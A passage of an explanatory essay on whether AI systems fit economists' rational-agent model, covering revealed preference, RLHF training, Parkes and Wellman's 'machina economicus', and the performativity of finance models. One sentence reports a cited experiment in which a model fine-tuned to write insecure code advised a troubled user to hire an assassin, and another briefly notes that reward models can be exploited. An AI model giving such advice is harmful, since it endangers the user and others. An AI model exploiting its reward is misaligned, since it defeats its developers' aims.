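# Machina economicus and the performativity of rational-agent models in AI design

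## The rational actor of economics, and how AI systems are trained

In economic theory, the rational actor, or *homo economicus*, always makes the best available choice given its preferences and beliefs. In 2015 the computer scientists David Parkes and Michael Wellman gave the name *machina economicus* to an AI agent that approximates the rational actor, and suggested that economic theory may describe such machines better than it describes people. Sociologists of economics had already shown that a theory can become more accurate because people use it, an effect they call performativity. Together, these ideas raise the question of whether and why AI systems fit the rational-agent model, which describes a system as choosing whatever maximizes a utility function or a reward. AI systems may fit the model because designers build, train and test them to fit it, or because any capable enough agent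 would, or they may hardly fit it at all.

The answer depends heavily on what "rational" means, and economists use the word for several different things.

### Preference, utility and revealed preference

In economics, an agent's preferences are a ranking of options. Preferences are complete if the agent can rank any two options (ties allowed), and transitive if an agent that prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C. A utility function gives each option a number, with higher numbers for options higher in the ranking. When outcomes are certain, only the order of the numbers matters, so 3, 2, 1 and 300, 20, 1 describe the same preferences. Utility is not a measure of pleasure or money. An agent is a utility maximizer if, for some utility function, it always chooses an option with the highest number available.

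A lottery that pays outcome C₁ with probability p₁, C₂ with probability p₂ and so on has expected utility p₁u(C₁) + p₂u(C₂) + … . John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved in the 1940s that an agent chooses as if it maximized expected utility when its preferences over lotteries satisfy four axioms: completeness, transitivity, continuity and independence. Continuity rules out outcomes so good or so bad that no probability could offset them. Independence means that an agent that prefers A to B must also prefer a coin flip between A and C to a coin flip between B and C, whatever C is. Leonard Savage later extended the theory to cases where nobody knows the odds. In these cases, the agent acts as if it had settled on one set of probabilities, which serve as its beliefs.

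Economists cannot observe preferences directly, so they infer them from purchases. If a shopper buys one bundle of goods when another would have cost no more, the purchased bundle is "revealed preferred" to the other, and strictly so if the other was cheaper. *Revealed preference and revealed preference cycles* (Dziewulski, Lanier and Quah, 2024) is a survey that centers on the generalized axiom of revealed preference, or GARP. A record of purchases satisfies GARP if no chain of these comparisons that includes a strict one leads from a bundle back to itself.

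An agent has an income of 10 to spend on two goods. At prices (1, 2) it buys two units of the first good and four of the second, a bundle (2, 4) that costs 1×2 + 2×4 = 10. When the prices change to (2, 1), it buys (4, 2), again for 10. At the first prices, (4, 2) would have cost only 1×4 + 2×2 = 8, so the agent revealed a strict preference for (2, 4). At the second prices, (2, 4) would have cost 8, so the agent revealed the opposite preference. These choices violate GARP, and no utility function that rises with the quantity of each good can explain both. If the agent had bought (6, 2) at the first prices and (2, 6) at the second, its choices would have satisfied GARP, since each bundle would have cost 14 at the other prices.

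A utility maximizer clearly satisfies GARP. In 1967 the economist Sydney Afriat proved the less obvious converse, that any finite record of purchases that satisfies GARP could have come from maximizing a single continuous, increasing utility function. Without a restriction such as "increasing," any record at all could have come from maximizing utility, as Dziewulski and colleagues note, because an agent indifferent between all bundles maximizes its utility whatever it buys. The claim that a system maximizes some utility function therefore rules out no behavior unless the function is restricted.

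Hardly anyone satisfies GARP exactly over many budgets, so economists also measure how close a chooser comes, usually with the critical cost efficiency index (CCEI). They multiply every budget by a factor e before making the comparisons, and the CCEI is the largest e at which the violations disappear. In the example above, e = 0.9 reduces each budget to 9. The passed-over bundle, at 8, is still strictly cheaper, so the cycle remains. At e = 0.8 the strict comparisons disappear, so the CCEI is 0.8.

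Echenique (2021), in *On the meaning of the Critical Cost Efficiency Index*, disputes the interpretation, found in many empirical papers, that a score of 0.8 means the chooser wastes 20% of their income. That interpretation happens to fit the example here, where buying each bundle at the other situation's prices would have cost 16 in total instead of 20. But Echenique gives another pair of purchases with the same CCEI where the swap saves 35%. He also compares two imaginary shoppers who both score 0.8, although one departs from a fixed taste in one period out of ten and the other switches tastes every period. Andrews (2026), in *Revealed Rationality*, points out that the index can equal 1 even when GARP fails, if one of the comparisons holds with exact equality. High scores do indicate nearly consistent choices, but a gap between two scores is weak evidence that one chooser is more rational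 than the other.

### Five standards of rationality

"Rational" can mean at least five things: making consistent choices, in the sense of the generalized axiom of revealed preference (GARP), maximizing expected utility, maximizing payoffs with risk neutrality, being self-interested, or playing an equilibrium strategy against other rational agents. An agent can meet one standard and fail another.

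An agent can be consistent without maximizing expected utility. Suppose the two goods are tickets, one paying 1 if a fair coin lands heads and the other paying 1 if it lands tails. At prices (1, 2) the agent buys (2, 4), and at prices (2, 1) it buys (1, 8). These choices satisfy GARP because (1, 8) would have cost 17 in the first situation, more than the 10 the agent spent, so there is no cycle. But an expected utility maximizer who likes money would never make the first purchase, since (4, 2) offers the same prizes with the same odds for 8 and leaves 2 to spend. People often make this kind of mistake. In *Approximate Expected Utility Rationalization* (2021), Echenique, Imai and Saito examined three large studies and found that subjects put more money on the more expensive of two securities in 24% to 34% of their choices. The rate was about the same among subjects with a perfect CCEI of 1.

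The two standards also diverge when odds are unknown. In *Ever since Ellsberg*, Dembo, Kariv and colleagues (2026) analysed an experiment in which 154 people divided money among three securities. Subjects knew that the second security would pay with probability 1/3, but for the other two they knew only that the probabilities added up to 2/3. Suppose someone always holds more of the second security than of either other one, even when the first or the third is cheaper. This makes sense when the first is cheaper only if its probability is below 1/3, and when the third is cheaper only if the third's probability is below 1/3. Both cannot be true, since the two probabilities add up to 2/3. No single set of beliefs explains the pattern, but it can be free of GARP violations and may simply reflect a dislike of unknown odds. Of the 154 subjects, 20 were perfectly consistent with maximizing some utility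 function, and none was perfectly consistent with expected utility.

People's incoherence goes beyond a few famous paradoxes. In a companion experiment with known odds, *Ever Since Allais*, Dembo, Kariv and colleagues (2025) found that for most subjects, failures of basic requirements such as transitivity were much larger than departures from independence, the less basic axiom that critics of expected utility have attacked most.

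Whether an expected-utility maximizer chooses the option with the highest average payoff depends on the shape of its utility function. *Artificial Intelligence and the Economics of Decision-Making* (Naudé, 2023) gives the standard classification: a linear function means risk neutrality, and a concave one, where each extra unit of money adds less utility than the last, means risk aversion. The St Petersburg gamble is an old illustration. Someone tosses a fair coin until it lands heads, and the gambler wins 2ⁿ if that happens on toss n. Each possible n adds (1/2)ⁿ × 2ⁿ = 1 to the average payoff, which is therefore infinite, so a risk-neutral agent would pay any price to play. If we leave existing wealth aside, an agent with logarithmic utility would value the gamble exactly as much as a sure payment of 4.

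The distinction between maximizing expected utility and being risk-neutral matters when researchers design tests. *Convergence to Utility Maximization and the Indifference Hypothesis* (2024) describes an experiment in which 53 subjects behaved as expected-utility maximizers in all 75 of their decisions. Of those subjects, 52 were risk-averse and one was risk-neutral, so a test that accepted only risk-neutral answers would have failed the 52.

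Consistent preferences need not be selfish, because they can be about anything, including other people's income. Andreoni and Miller (2002), in *Giving According to GARP*, asked 176 economics students to divide tokens between themselves and an anonymous partner, and varied how much a token was worth to each side. This gave generosity a price, so GARP could be applied to it as to any other purchase. Eighteen students violated at least one of the revealed-preference axioms, but only three fell below a CCEI of 0.95, the paper's threshold for a serious violation. Simulated subjects choosing at random on the eight budgets that most students faced would have violated the axioms 78% of the time. Only 40 of the students were perfectly selfish, while another 25 always equalized the payoffs and 11 gave the tokens to whichever person they were worth more to, and all three patterns fit a textbook utility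 function.

Equilibrium play concerns games, where the best choice depends on what others do. Foley (2002), in *The Strange History of the Economic Agent*, explains it using von Neumann's wartime setting. A pilot turns left or right while an anti-aircraft gunner aims left or right, and the plane goes down if the two choices match. In equilibrium, where neither side can gain by changing strategy alone, both choose at random with equal odds. Suppose the gunner fires right 60% of the time. A pilot who knows this and always turns left escapes 60% of the time, while an equilibrium player would escape half the time. That pilot maximizes expected utility without playing the equilibrium strategy. A departure from equilibrium may therefore be a blunder or a good response to a weak opponent, and an observer can't tell which from the choice alone.

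Consistent preferences protect an agent from money pumps (series of trades that drain money from an agent with circular preferences), and consistent beliefs protect it from Dutch books (sets of bets that lose money whatever happens). But consistency doesn't determine the agent's goal. Andrews stresses that an agent can satisfy every axiom of expected utility with terrible beliefs and a terrible utility function.

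### Objectives that a designer writes

AI researchers borrowed the language of maximization long ago. Naudé lists the names AI uses for something like a utility function: objective function, value function, reward function and, with the sign reversed, loss function. The term "reward" causes the most confusion. It means the number a training process gives to a system's behaviour in order to change later behaviour.

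Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, explains the idea with a thermostat that has to keep a room at 70°F. The reward is 1 whenever the temperature is within two degrees of the target and 0 otherwise. At first the thermostat switches the heater on and off at random. Over many trials the learning algorithm makes the actions that led to more reward more likely, until the heater comes on when the room is cold and goes off when it is warm. This is reinforcement learning. Formally, the algorithm looks for the policy (the rule from situations to actions) with the highest expected value of

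r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

where rₜ is the reward at step t and γ, a number between 0 and 1, sets how much later rewards count.

The designer wrote that objective, as with a classical game-playing program, which is rewarded for winning, and a planning program. The planner fits the rational-agent model most closely. Rawat (2026) notes in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics* that planning by dynamic programming requires both the reward function and the rules by which the world changes, so that the program can calculate the best action in every state. Reinforcement learning needs only samples of what happened and what reward followed. The rational-agent model accurately describes how the planner works, up to the limits of its computing power, and nobody has to infer the planner's objective.

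### How a language model is trained

A language model begins without any such goal. In the first stage, pretraining, developers take a network with random settings and adjust it to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) across a huge body of text. The training objective is to reduce prediction error on text, and the resulting system continues documents. Lambert gave one such model, Llama 3.1 405B Base, the opening "The president of the united states in 2006 was". It continued with George W. Bush, then moved on to the governor of Florida, to John McCain and to some calendar trivia, as a web page might.

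Developers next train the model on example answers, so that it responds to instructions. After that comes training on human preferences, usually through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare two answers to the same prompt and pick the better one. Developers then train a second network, the reward model, to predict these picks by giving each answer a score, typically on the assumption that

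probability that A beats B = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

where r is the score and e is the mathematical constant. The larger the gap between two scores, the surer the predicted verdict. Finally the language model writes new answers, the reward model scores them, and the training algorithm shifts the language model towards answers that score well, usually with a penalty for drifting too far from where it started. For InstructGPT, the 2022 OpenAI model that set the pattern, Lambert gives about 10,000 example answers, 33,000 prompts for the reward model and 31,000 for the reinforcement learning.

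A reward model is a utility function that developers estimate from the choices of people who compare answers, an approach economists call revealed preference. The approach's difficulties carry over to reward models. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that a bare comparison may hide how strongly someone prefers an answer. Lambert adds that a person's preferences can drift while labeling many examples in a row, and that measured preferences may not be transitive.

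The newest stage is reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers, such as mathematics problems and code. A program checks the answers, so the reward does not depend on human taste. The model makes several attempts at each problem, and training makes attempts like the correct ones more likely. If all the attempts succeed or all fail, they earn the same reward and the model learns nothing from the problem. Lambert reports that many developers therefore keep only problems that the starting model solves between 20% and 80% of the time. *What Broke & Why* (2026) makes the related point that reinforcement learning reshapes attempts a model already makes and cannot reward one it never makes.

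Tülu 3, an openly documented model from 2024, went through a small version of this stage, with about 10,000 prompts. The Chinese company DeepSeek ran it on a far larger scale for R1, a reasoning model released in January 2025. Reasoning models are language models further trained to work through problems step by step. Their developers often dropped the penalty for drifting from the starting model, partly because a program that checks answers is harder to exploit than a model of human preferences. By 2026 several laboratories were training separate specialist models in this way and then combining their skills in one model, as Kimi K3 did with nine specialists.

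The reward is used only during training. A reward model or a checking program scores an answer, and the training algorithm adjusts the network. The finished model then answers users without the scorer or the training algorithm. A planner uses its objective at every step, whereas a language model has no line of code that states its objective. Rawat describes engineers as people who take the objective as given and compute the best behaviour, and economists as people who watch behaviour and try to recover the objective. Engineers working with language models now face the economists' problem of recovering an objective from behaviour.

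## The claim that machines will fit the rational-actor model better than people

The original case for machina economicus rested on systems whose objectives a designer had written. Parkes and Wellman (2015), in their *Science* review article *Economic reasoning and artificial intelligence*, made three claims that are easily confused. The first is that AI research aims to build rational agents. The second is that AI agents may come close enough to rationality for economists to model them usefully as rational. The third, which follows from the first two, is that economic theory may fit artificial agents better than it fits humans.

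### How firmly Parkes and Wellman hold each claim

*Economic Reasoning and Artificial Intelligence* (2015) states that AI researchers "aim to construct a synthetic homo economicus". A field can have this aim even if no machine ever achieves it. *(Ir)rationality in AI* (2023), a survey, distinguishes between using expected utility theory to describe how agents choose and using it to advise how they should choose. Reinforcement learning uses it as advice, to decide which action an agent should take. An engineer whose program violates the theory therefore has a reason to change the program, whereas economists who find that people violate it have a reason to doubt the theory as a description.

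Parkes and Wellman ask what would follow if AI succeeded in building rational agents, or at least came close enough that it would be useful to describe its agents as rational. This is a modest standard, since a model that ignores a bidder's small mistakes may still predict its bids well.

They also hedge the comparison with people, writing that theories of normative design "may prove more relevant" for artificial agents. These theories concern which rules would lead rational participants in a market or auction to a good outcome, so the claim covers only part of economics.

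Parkes was blunter about the limits in interviews. In *The unintended consequences of rationality*, which Harvard's engineering school published on the day the paper appeared, Parkes said that "we don't believe that the AI will be fully rational", because there are problems that no machine can solve optimally. Machina economicus might therefore need its own economic theories. A few months later, in Harvard Magazine's *Rationality and Robots*, Parkes added that AI may depart from rationality in different ways from people. If so, behavioral economics, which studies how people depart from rationality, won't necessarily describe machines.

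Parkes and Wellman suggested that AI agents might respect the assumptions of rationality more than people do. Some later writers state this without qualification. For example, *Machina Economicus* (2024), a paper on smart energy networks, describes it as a property of such agents.

### The idea in 1995

Wellman had laid the groundwork in a short 1995 essay, *The Economic Approach to Artificial Intelligence*. He argued that every computation involves allocating resources, because a machine that works on one thing gives up the chance to work on another. To choose well, it has to weigh the benefits of what it does against the benefits of what it forgoes, which is an economic problem.

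The essay also drew on an idea the AI pioneer Allen Newell published in 1982. Newell proposed that we can describe a machine at the "knowledge level" by attributing knowledge, goals and available actions to it, and then predict that it will take any action it knows will lead to one of its goals. For example, someone can predict that a good chess program will capture an undefended queen without reading its code. Wellman thought Newell's principle was incomplete because it offered no satisfactory way to handle goals that an agent can achieve to varying degrees, or to weigh one goal against another. Economists handle both with utilities and probabilities. Rationality in this sense means that the agent's beliefs, preferences and actions are coherent with one another.

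Economists use this "rationality abstraction" to simplify the people they study. Wellman wrote that AI researchers try to make it a workable approximation of the machines they build. They therefore use the model as a specification as well as a description, so it is more likely to be accurate for machines than for people if the engineering succeeds.

The comparison with people also dates from 1995. In *Economic Mechanism Design for Computerized Agents*, Varian (1995) accepted the complaint that game theory takes a "hyper-rational" view of humans, but suggested that this view might suit software agents, which presumably have much more computing power. One of Varian's examples shows why computing power isn't enough. If a selling agent accepts any offer above its owner's minimum price, a buyer can start at zero and raise the offer in small steps until the agent accepts barely more than the minimum.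 The agent gets its owner a poor price even though it follows its rule without error.

### Poker and the travel market

Parkes and Wellman supported their argument with working systems, including a poker program. In January 2015, Bowling, Burch and colleagues' *Heads-up Limit Hold’em Poker is Solved* announced a nearly perfect strategy for a two-player version of Texas hold'em with fixed bet sizes. The game has about 3.19 × 10¹⁴ points at which a player must act without seeing the opponent's cards.

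Their algorithm improved its strategy by playing against itself. At each decision point, it kept a regret score for every action, which measured how much better that action would have done than its current strategy. It then gave more weight to the actions with positive regret and repeated the process. After 1,579 rounds, which took 4,800 processor cores more than two months, the strategy was close to an equilibrium.

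Against the worst possible opponent, the strategy does worse than a perfect one by 0.986 thousandths of a big blind (the unit of stakes) per hand, just under the threshold of one thousandth that Bowling and colleagues set. Someone who played 200 hands an hour, 12 hours a day, for 70 years would play about 61 million hands, and luck would still make it hard to tell a loss rate that small from zero.

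Parkes called this perfect rationality in that setting. He was right only in the equilibrium sense: like the equilibrium pilot in the anti-aircraft example, the program doesn't adapt to exploit a weak opponent. Its play does differ from people's in ways that support Parkes and Wellman's comparison. When it isn't the dealer, it folds fewer hands than most people do. As the dealer, it almost never makes the last permitted raise in the first round, even with a pair of aces, whereas some strong players make it with many hands. Game theory describes the program better than those players. But Bowling and colleagues computed the strategy from game theory, and the rules of poker gave them every payoff. Their result shows that designers can make a machine fit the theory when they know the payoffs and have enough computing power, but it is weak evidence about machines built in other ways.

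The other example is a market, the 2002 Trading Agent Competition, in which eight programs at a time acted as travel agents, each buying flights, hotel rooms and entertainment for eight clients. A program's score was the value of the trips to its clients minus what it spent. Hotel prices were hard to predict because each hotel had only 16 rooms a night, and nobody knew the final price until the auction closed. *Price Prediction in a Trading Agent Competition* (Wellman, Reeves and colleagues, 2011; first appeared in 2004) compared the programs' opening forecasts across 60 games.

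Most programs that made forecasts used average prices from earlier games. One called ATTac used machine learning to relate hotel prices to features of each game, such as the initial flight prices. Walverine, which Wellman's own group at the University of Michigan built, used no past prices. It looked for a competitive equilibrium, a set of prices at which demand equals supply if every buyer treats prices as beyond their control. Starting from a guess, it repeatedly applied the rule

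new price = old price + α × (rooms demanded − 16)

where α sets the size of each adjustment. The price of a hotel night rose if buyers would want more than 16 rooms and fell if they would want fewer, until demand roughly matched supply.

Walverine's forecasts were about as accurate as those of the version of ATTac trained on the previous year's games, and significantly better than all the others. Wellman and colleagues found this striking given the "manifest unreality" of the model's assumptions.

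Walverine did without data partly because its designers knew the number of rooms, the formula for the value of a trip, and the distribution from which the game drew the preferences of the 56 clients that Walverine couldn't see. Economists rarely know anything comparable about a real market. Walverine's forecasts also depended on current flight prices, which only three of the programs used. When Wellman and colleagues withheld those prices, the average cost of its forecasting errors rose from 38.0 to 47.9 per client.

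The experiment also tested a theory of prices, not a theory of how individual traders behave. Equilibrium theory forecast the prices well even though the programs that produced them used a mix of methods, many of them crude. Good forecasts didn't make Walverine the best trader. It finished fifth of eight in the final, and the winner, WhiteBear, forecast prices from past averages. Since no humans traded in these games, the results don't show whether the theory would have predicted people less well.

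### Limits of computation

Perfect rationality can require more computation than any machine has. *Information-Theoretic Bounded Rationality* (2015) locates the problem in very large, unstructured choice spaces, where an agent has to examine the options one by one. *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents* (1995) proposes a more realistic standard, bounded optimality, which an agent meets if it runs the best program its hardware allows.

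Parkes and Wellman concede the point about perfection, but their comparison with people still holds, because a machine can fall well short of the ideal and still be closer to it than we are. Naudé gives two reasons to expect this: AI agents face fewer computational limits than humans, and they can unlearn biases. The practical limits also change over time. Bowling and colleagues recall that in 1997 the computer scientists Daphne Koller and Avi Pfeffer thought it unlikely that anyone would ever solve full-scale poker. A version of poker was solved in 2015, though it was the smallest one that people play competitively.

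Economists can also include the cost of thinking in the model. In a version that Naudé describes, an agent starts with some probability of choosing each option, p₀, and moves to new probabilities, p, so as to maximize

(1 − β) × expected utility − β × D(p, p₀)

where D measures how far the agent has moved from its starting point (technically, the Kullback-Leibler divergence) and β, between 0 and 1, is the weight on the cost of moving. Suppose there are two options, worth 1 and 0, and the agent starts out equally likely to choose either. With β = 0.5 it picks the better option about 73% of the time, and with β = 0.1 it does so more than 99.9% of the time. This keeps the machinery of maximization, but at a price: economists would have to estimate β and p₀ for each kind of machine before they could predict much.

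### Small worlds

Even unlimited computing power would not help an agent that doesn't know what its options are. Savage, who extended expected utility to unknown odds, thought the theory belonged in "small worlds", where an agent can always plan for every contingency in advance. In a large world, some decisions can only be made when the situation arises. Naudé (2022) argued in *The Future Economics of Artificial Intelligence* that expected utility theory confines AI to small worlds, and restated the argument in a 2024 chapter with Thomas Gries and Nicola Dimitri.

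Both of the examples above fit this description. The poker program plays with a fixed deck, and the travel game specifies every trip a client could take. One reply is that designers can create small worlds on purpose. An advertising auction has a fixed set of slots and accepts bids in a fixed form, so the theory could be useful there even if it is useless for planning a career. Since Parkes and Wellman were mainly interested in designing rules of this kind, the objection is weaker against them than against anyone who claims that machines will be rational in general.

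Naudé's claim that AI systems stay in small worlds has aged badly. In 2023 Naudé counted chatbots among the narrow applications and suggested that worries about AI alignment (getting AI systems to do what people intend) might therefore lose some urgency. But companies have since released agents that operate web browsers and carry out long, open-ended tasks. *An Economy of AI Agents* (Hadfield and Koh, 2025) quotes an example of what developers have in mind, an instruction to turn $100,000 into $1 million on a retail platform within a few months. Nobody could list all the options and outcomes of such a task in advance. AI systems now work in such settings, even though expected utility theory may still be a poor guide to behavior there.

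### Complexity and disequilibrium

Daneke's *Machina-economicus or homo-complexicus* (2020) attacks the project from the standpoint of complexity economics, which studies economies as evolving systems that are usually out of equilibrium. Daneke fears that economists will use machina economicus to prop up a discredited theory of human behavior by replacing real people and institutions with simple machine models that behave as the theory requires. This is a reasonable warning about misuse, but it doesn't count against Parkes and Wellman's comparison, which assumes that the theory fits people poorly.

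Daneke's point about equilibrium is harder to answer. *Rational Choice and Artificial Intelligence* (2017) argues that an economy made up entirely of rational machines would probably look like the one in neoclassical textbooks. Complexity economists deny that the behavior of a whole economy can be safely inferred from that of its parts. Some of Parkes's own examples support them. When search engines charged advertisers whatever they bid, bidding robots competed for positions on the page, and prices rose and fell in a sawtooth pattern until Google changed the rules. In 2011 a price war between robots left an out-of-print biology book about flies listed on Amazon for $23 million. The travel game is evidence against them, since an equilibrium model forecast its prices well. However, its rules were fixed and the clients' preferences came from a known distribution. Whether machines produce an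 orderly market seems to depend at least as much on the market's rules as on how rational each machine is.

### Systems without a written utility function

The biggest change since 2015 is in the machines. Walverine's code contained a formula for the value of a trip. The leading systems are now language models, and their makers did not write a utility function into them. *From Economic Agents to Agentic Economies* (2026) describes how such models act as economic agents in simulations. They reason in words, recall their own past and revise their strategies by reflecting on it, while the underlying network stays fixed.

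Hadfield and Koh accept that AI developers still build systems by optimization, so the research aim that Parkes and Wellman described remains, but it is now a weaker basis for predicting behavior. Human ratings, written principles and rewards shape a language model's behavior, but none of them fully specifies what its developers want. Hadfield and Koh compare this to an employment contract, which can't cover every situation either. Even if AI agents are optimizers, they write, "we cannot be sure what they are optimizing". In one experiment they cite, a model that researchers had fine-tuned to write insecure code suggested that a user with marital troubles hire an assassin.

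Some tests find that language models behave like textbook rational agents, but Hadfield and Koh do not accept that economists can simply relabel their existing models. They consider the evidence too limited, especially on whether language models have stable beliefs, and note that findings about one generation of language models may not hold for the next. Small differences between humans and machines could also grow large once many agents respond to one another. Like Parkes in 2015, they expect economists will need new theories.

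## How economic theories have changed the markets and people they describe

Some engineers deliberately build machines to fit economic theory. Economists have also changed what they study, though often without meaning to. Sociologists have traced how this happens in markets, and their best-documented case is a formula for pricing stock options. The formula became much more accurate after traders began to use it, but it has fitted prices poorly since a stock market crash that its use may have helped cause.

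### From wedding vows to markets

The philosopher J. L. Austin coined the word "performative" for utterances that do something instead of reporting something. He explained on BBC radio in 1956 that someone who says "I do" at a wedding is getting married, not describing a marriage. The words work only if both partners are free to marry and an authorized person conducts the ceremony.

False beliefs can also become true because people act on them. In 1948 the sociologist Robert K. Merton called this a self-fulfilling prophecy and illustrated it with a bank run. A rumor spreads that a sound bank is about to fail. Depositors rush to withdraw their money, and since no bank keeps enough cash to pay everyone at once, the bank fails.

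The French sociologist Michel Callon applied the idea of performativity to economics in *The Laws of the Markets* (1998). Callon argued that *homo economicus* exists because he is "formatted, framed and equipped with prostheses", not because he describes human nature. The prostheses are tools and procedures that help people calculate, many of which come from economics. Callon used "economics" broadly, to include accounting and marketing as well as academic theory.

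One of Callon's examples was a strawberry market in the Sologne region of France, which the sociologist Marie-France Garcia-Parpet had studied. In the early 1980s, an adviser trained in economics helped growers set up a computerized auction to replace private deals with local brokers. Growers sorted their strawberries into standard grades, and buyers bid on them in front of an electronic display. The auction looked much like a textbook market because its designers had that model in mind. Buyers and growers may not have become more calculating by nature, but they now had prices they could compare.

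### MacKenzie's levels of performativity

The Edinburgh sociologist Donald MacKenzie made Callon's thesis easier to test by distinguishing several levels of performativity in *An Engine, Not a Camera* (2006). The weakest, generic performativity, means only that people outside universities use some piece of economics. A firm that consults an economic model and then does what it would have done anyway meets this standard.

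Performativity is "effective" if using an economic theory makes a difference. Between 1955 and 1964, for example, Milton Friedman and his colleagues at the University of Chicago trained a group of Chilean economists. Under General Pinochet's government, these "Chicago Boys" set out to rebuild Chile's economy along free-market lines.

In Barnesian performativity, an even stronger form, using a model makes the world more like the model. MacKenzie named it after the sociologist Barry Barnes, who studied facts that exist because people accept them. Pieces of paper are money, for instance, if everyone treats them as money. Index funds are a financial example. The Capital Asset Pricing Model, a theory of share prices from the 1960s, implied that all investors hold the same mix of risky assets, which was plainly false. But financial economists found that professional managers rarely beat the market,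 and this led firms to launch funds that hold all the shares in an index. As these funds grew, more investors came to hold the same mix, so the prediction became less wrong.

Using a model can also make the world less like the model, an effect called counterperformativity. In *Counterperformativity*, MacKenzie and Bamford give the example of the credit ratings behind the 2007–08 banking crisis. Rating agencies used mathematical models to grade securities made of many mortgages or other debts, and they let the banks that built these securities download the models. A bank could then search for the package of debts that paid the most interest and still earned a high rating. Since riskier borrowers pay more interest, this amounted to a search for the riskiest package that would pass. In 2006, the rating agency Standard & Poor's made assumptions about defaults on securities backed by subprime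 mortgages (loans to people with poor credit) that were defensible given past experience, but actual default rates were around a hundred times higher.

MacKenzie prefers these terms to Merton's "self-fulfilling prophecy" partly because that phrase suggests that everything happens in people's heads. A model can also work through software, procedures and regulations, so it can have effects even if the people who use it doubt it or have never heard of it. The phrase also suggests that the belief was initially false or arbitrary, which MacKenzie does not want to imply about finance theory.

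To detect Barnesian performativity, a researcher can compare how well a model fits a market before and after people adopt the model. A closer fit afterwards is evidence, but not proof, because something else may have changed at the same time.

### A formula for the price of an option

A call option gives its holder the right to buy a share at a set price, called the strike price, on or before a given date. If the share is worth more than the strike price on that date, the option is worth the difference, and otherwise it is worth nothing. Options looked a lot like gambling, so Britain banned them in 1734 and Illinois in 1874. Nobody had a convincing way to price options until the economists Fischer Black and Myron Scholes found one at the end of the 1960s. Their colleague Robert C. Merton, the sociologist's son, refined the argument.

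In a simplified example, a share costs 100 today and will be worth either 110 or 90 tomorrow. An option to buy it tomorrow for 100 will therefore be worth either 10 or 0. Someone could get the same result by borrowing 45 without interest, adding 5 of their own and buying half a share. If the share rises, the half share is worth 55, which leaves 10 after repaying the loan. If it falls, the half share is worth 45, which leaves nothing. The option must therefore cost 5 as well. If it cost 7, a trader could sell it, put 5 of the proceeds towards the half share, borrow the rest, and keep 2 without risk.

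This calculation does not use the probability that the share will rise, so an optimist and a pessimist who agree on the two possible outcomes should agree on the price.

Black, Scholes and Merton extended this reasoning to shares whose prices change continuously. The half share and the loan become a "replicating portfolio" that the trader keeps adjusting as the share price moves. For a basic call option on a share that pays no dividends, the price is

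C = S × N(d₁) − K × e^(−rT) × N(d₂)

d₁ = [ln(S/K) + (r + σ²/2)T] / (σ√T), and d₂ = d₁ − σ√T

Here S is the share price, K is the strike price, T is the time left in years, r is the interest rate and σ is the volatility, a measure of how much the share price fluctuates. N(x) is the probability that a draw from the standard bell curve is below x. N(d₁) is the number of shares to hold, and the second term is the amount to borrow. If the share price and strike price are both 100, the option has a year left and the interest rate is zero, it is worth about 8 at 20% volatility and about 12 at 30%.

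Volatility is the only input that traders cannot look up or measure fairly directly. But they can run the formula backwards, taking an option's market price and finding the volatility that would produce it, which they call the option's implied volatility. Since volatility is a property of the share, not the option, the model predicts that all options on the same share with the same expiration date will have the same implied volatility.

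### How the model came to fit the market

Black and Scholes's 1973 paper assumed that traders could buy and sell without fees, borrow any amount at the lowest interest rate, and sell borrowed shares without penalty. It also assumed that share prices follow a random walk in which very large jumps are extremely rare. *An Equation and its Worlds* (MacKenzie, 2003) describes the assumptions about trading as "wildly unrealistic" at the time. Commissions were high, and a Federal Reserve rule, Regulation T, prevented investors from buying shares entirely on credit.

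Option prices initially didn't fit the Black-Scholes formula well. Black and Scholes tested it on the diaries of a New York options broker and found that it was only roughly right, with sellers generally getting more than the formula's price. The Chicago Board Options Exchange, the first modern options exchange, opened on April 26, 1973. Mathew Gladstein, a trader who had hired Scholes and Merton to supply him with theoretical prices, found that options there cost 30 to 40% more than the model implied. MacKenzie and Bamford recount that Gladstein phoned Scholes in a panic and told him the model was a joke. Scholes and Merton checked their work and told him it was right, so Gladstein asked his firm for more money to sell the overpriced options. Scholes's student Dan Galai later found that prices in Chicago had initially fitted the formula even less well than those in New York.

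Black began selling traders printed sheets of theoretical prices. The instructions for new subscribers explained how to find two options on the same share with different implied volatilities, buy the cheaper one and sell the more expensive one. This strategy, which traders call spreading, raises the price of the cheaper option and lowers the price of the other, which brings their implied volatilities closer together.

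The economist Mark Rubinstein checked for this pattern in the most thorough early tests of the model. He used the exchange's own records of trades in the 30 most active classes of options between August 1976 and August 1978. In one case, options on Polaroid shares with the same terms traded at $3.25, $3.375 and $3.50 while the share price stayed at $37.50. Rubinstein averaged such prices and left out the first and last 1,000 seconds of each trading day, when he thought other pressures distorted them. The model broadly passed his tests, and by 1986 the prices of stock-index options typically deviated from the model's prices by less than 1%, according to figures cited in *Constructing a market, performing theory* (MacKenzie and Millo, 2003).

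Spreading is the best evidence that the model's use helped it pass Rubinstein's test, because traders who followed Black's instructions removed the same differences that Rubinstein looked for.

The general fall in option prices is weaker evidence because the model came into use just as the exchange opened. Before then, brokers had often sold options to members of the public who couldn't easily compare prices. On the exchange, professionals competed to buy and sell standard contracts. MacKenzie and Bamford concede that nobody can say how much of the fall was due to this competition and how much to the model.

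The model's assumptions about trading also became more realistic. Much of this had other causes, such as cheaper computing and the political popularity of free markets, but the model also contributed. For example, the model assumed unlimited borrowing, and regulators allowed the exchange's professional traders to buy shares entirely with borrowed money, as long as they held roughly the number that the model prescribed to offset their options.

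The economists' work also made options respectable. Before the exchange opened, one regulator had compared them to marijuana and thalidomide. Burton Rissman, the exchange's lawyer, told MacKenzie that talk of gambling disappeared after the economists' work because people now saw options trading as efficient pricing. A more respectable market could attract more traders, which would make it more like the busy, competitive market in the theory.

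### Portfolio insurance and the crash of 1987

In 1976 the economist Hayne Leland realized that investors could also use the replicating portfolio to protect themselves against a falling market. A put option offers this protection because it gives its holder the right to sell a share at a set price, but puts are expensive. Investors could instead imitate a put by trading the shares, a method that became known as portfolio insurance.

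We can show how this works by adding a second day to the example above. After rising to 110, the share goes to either 120 or 100, and after falling to 90, it goes to either 100 or 80. An investor who has one share and 5 in cash wants to end up with at least 100. They sell half the share at the start. If the price falls to 90, they sell the other half and have 100 in cash. If it rises to 110, they buy back the half they sold and own a whole share, which will be worth at least 100.

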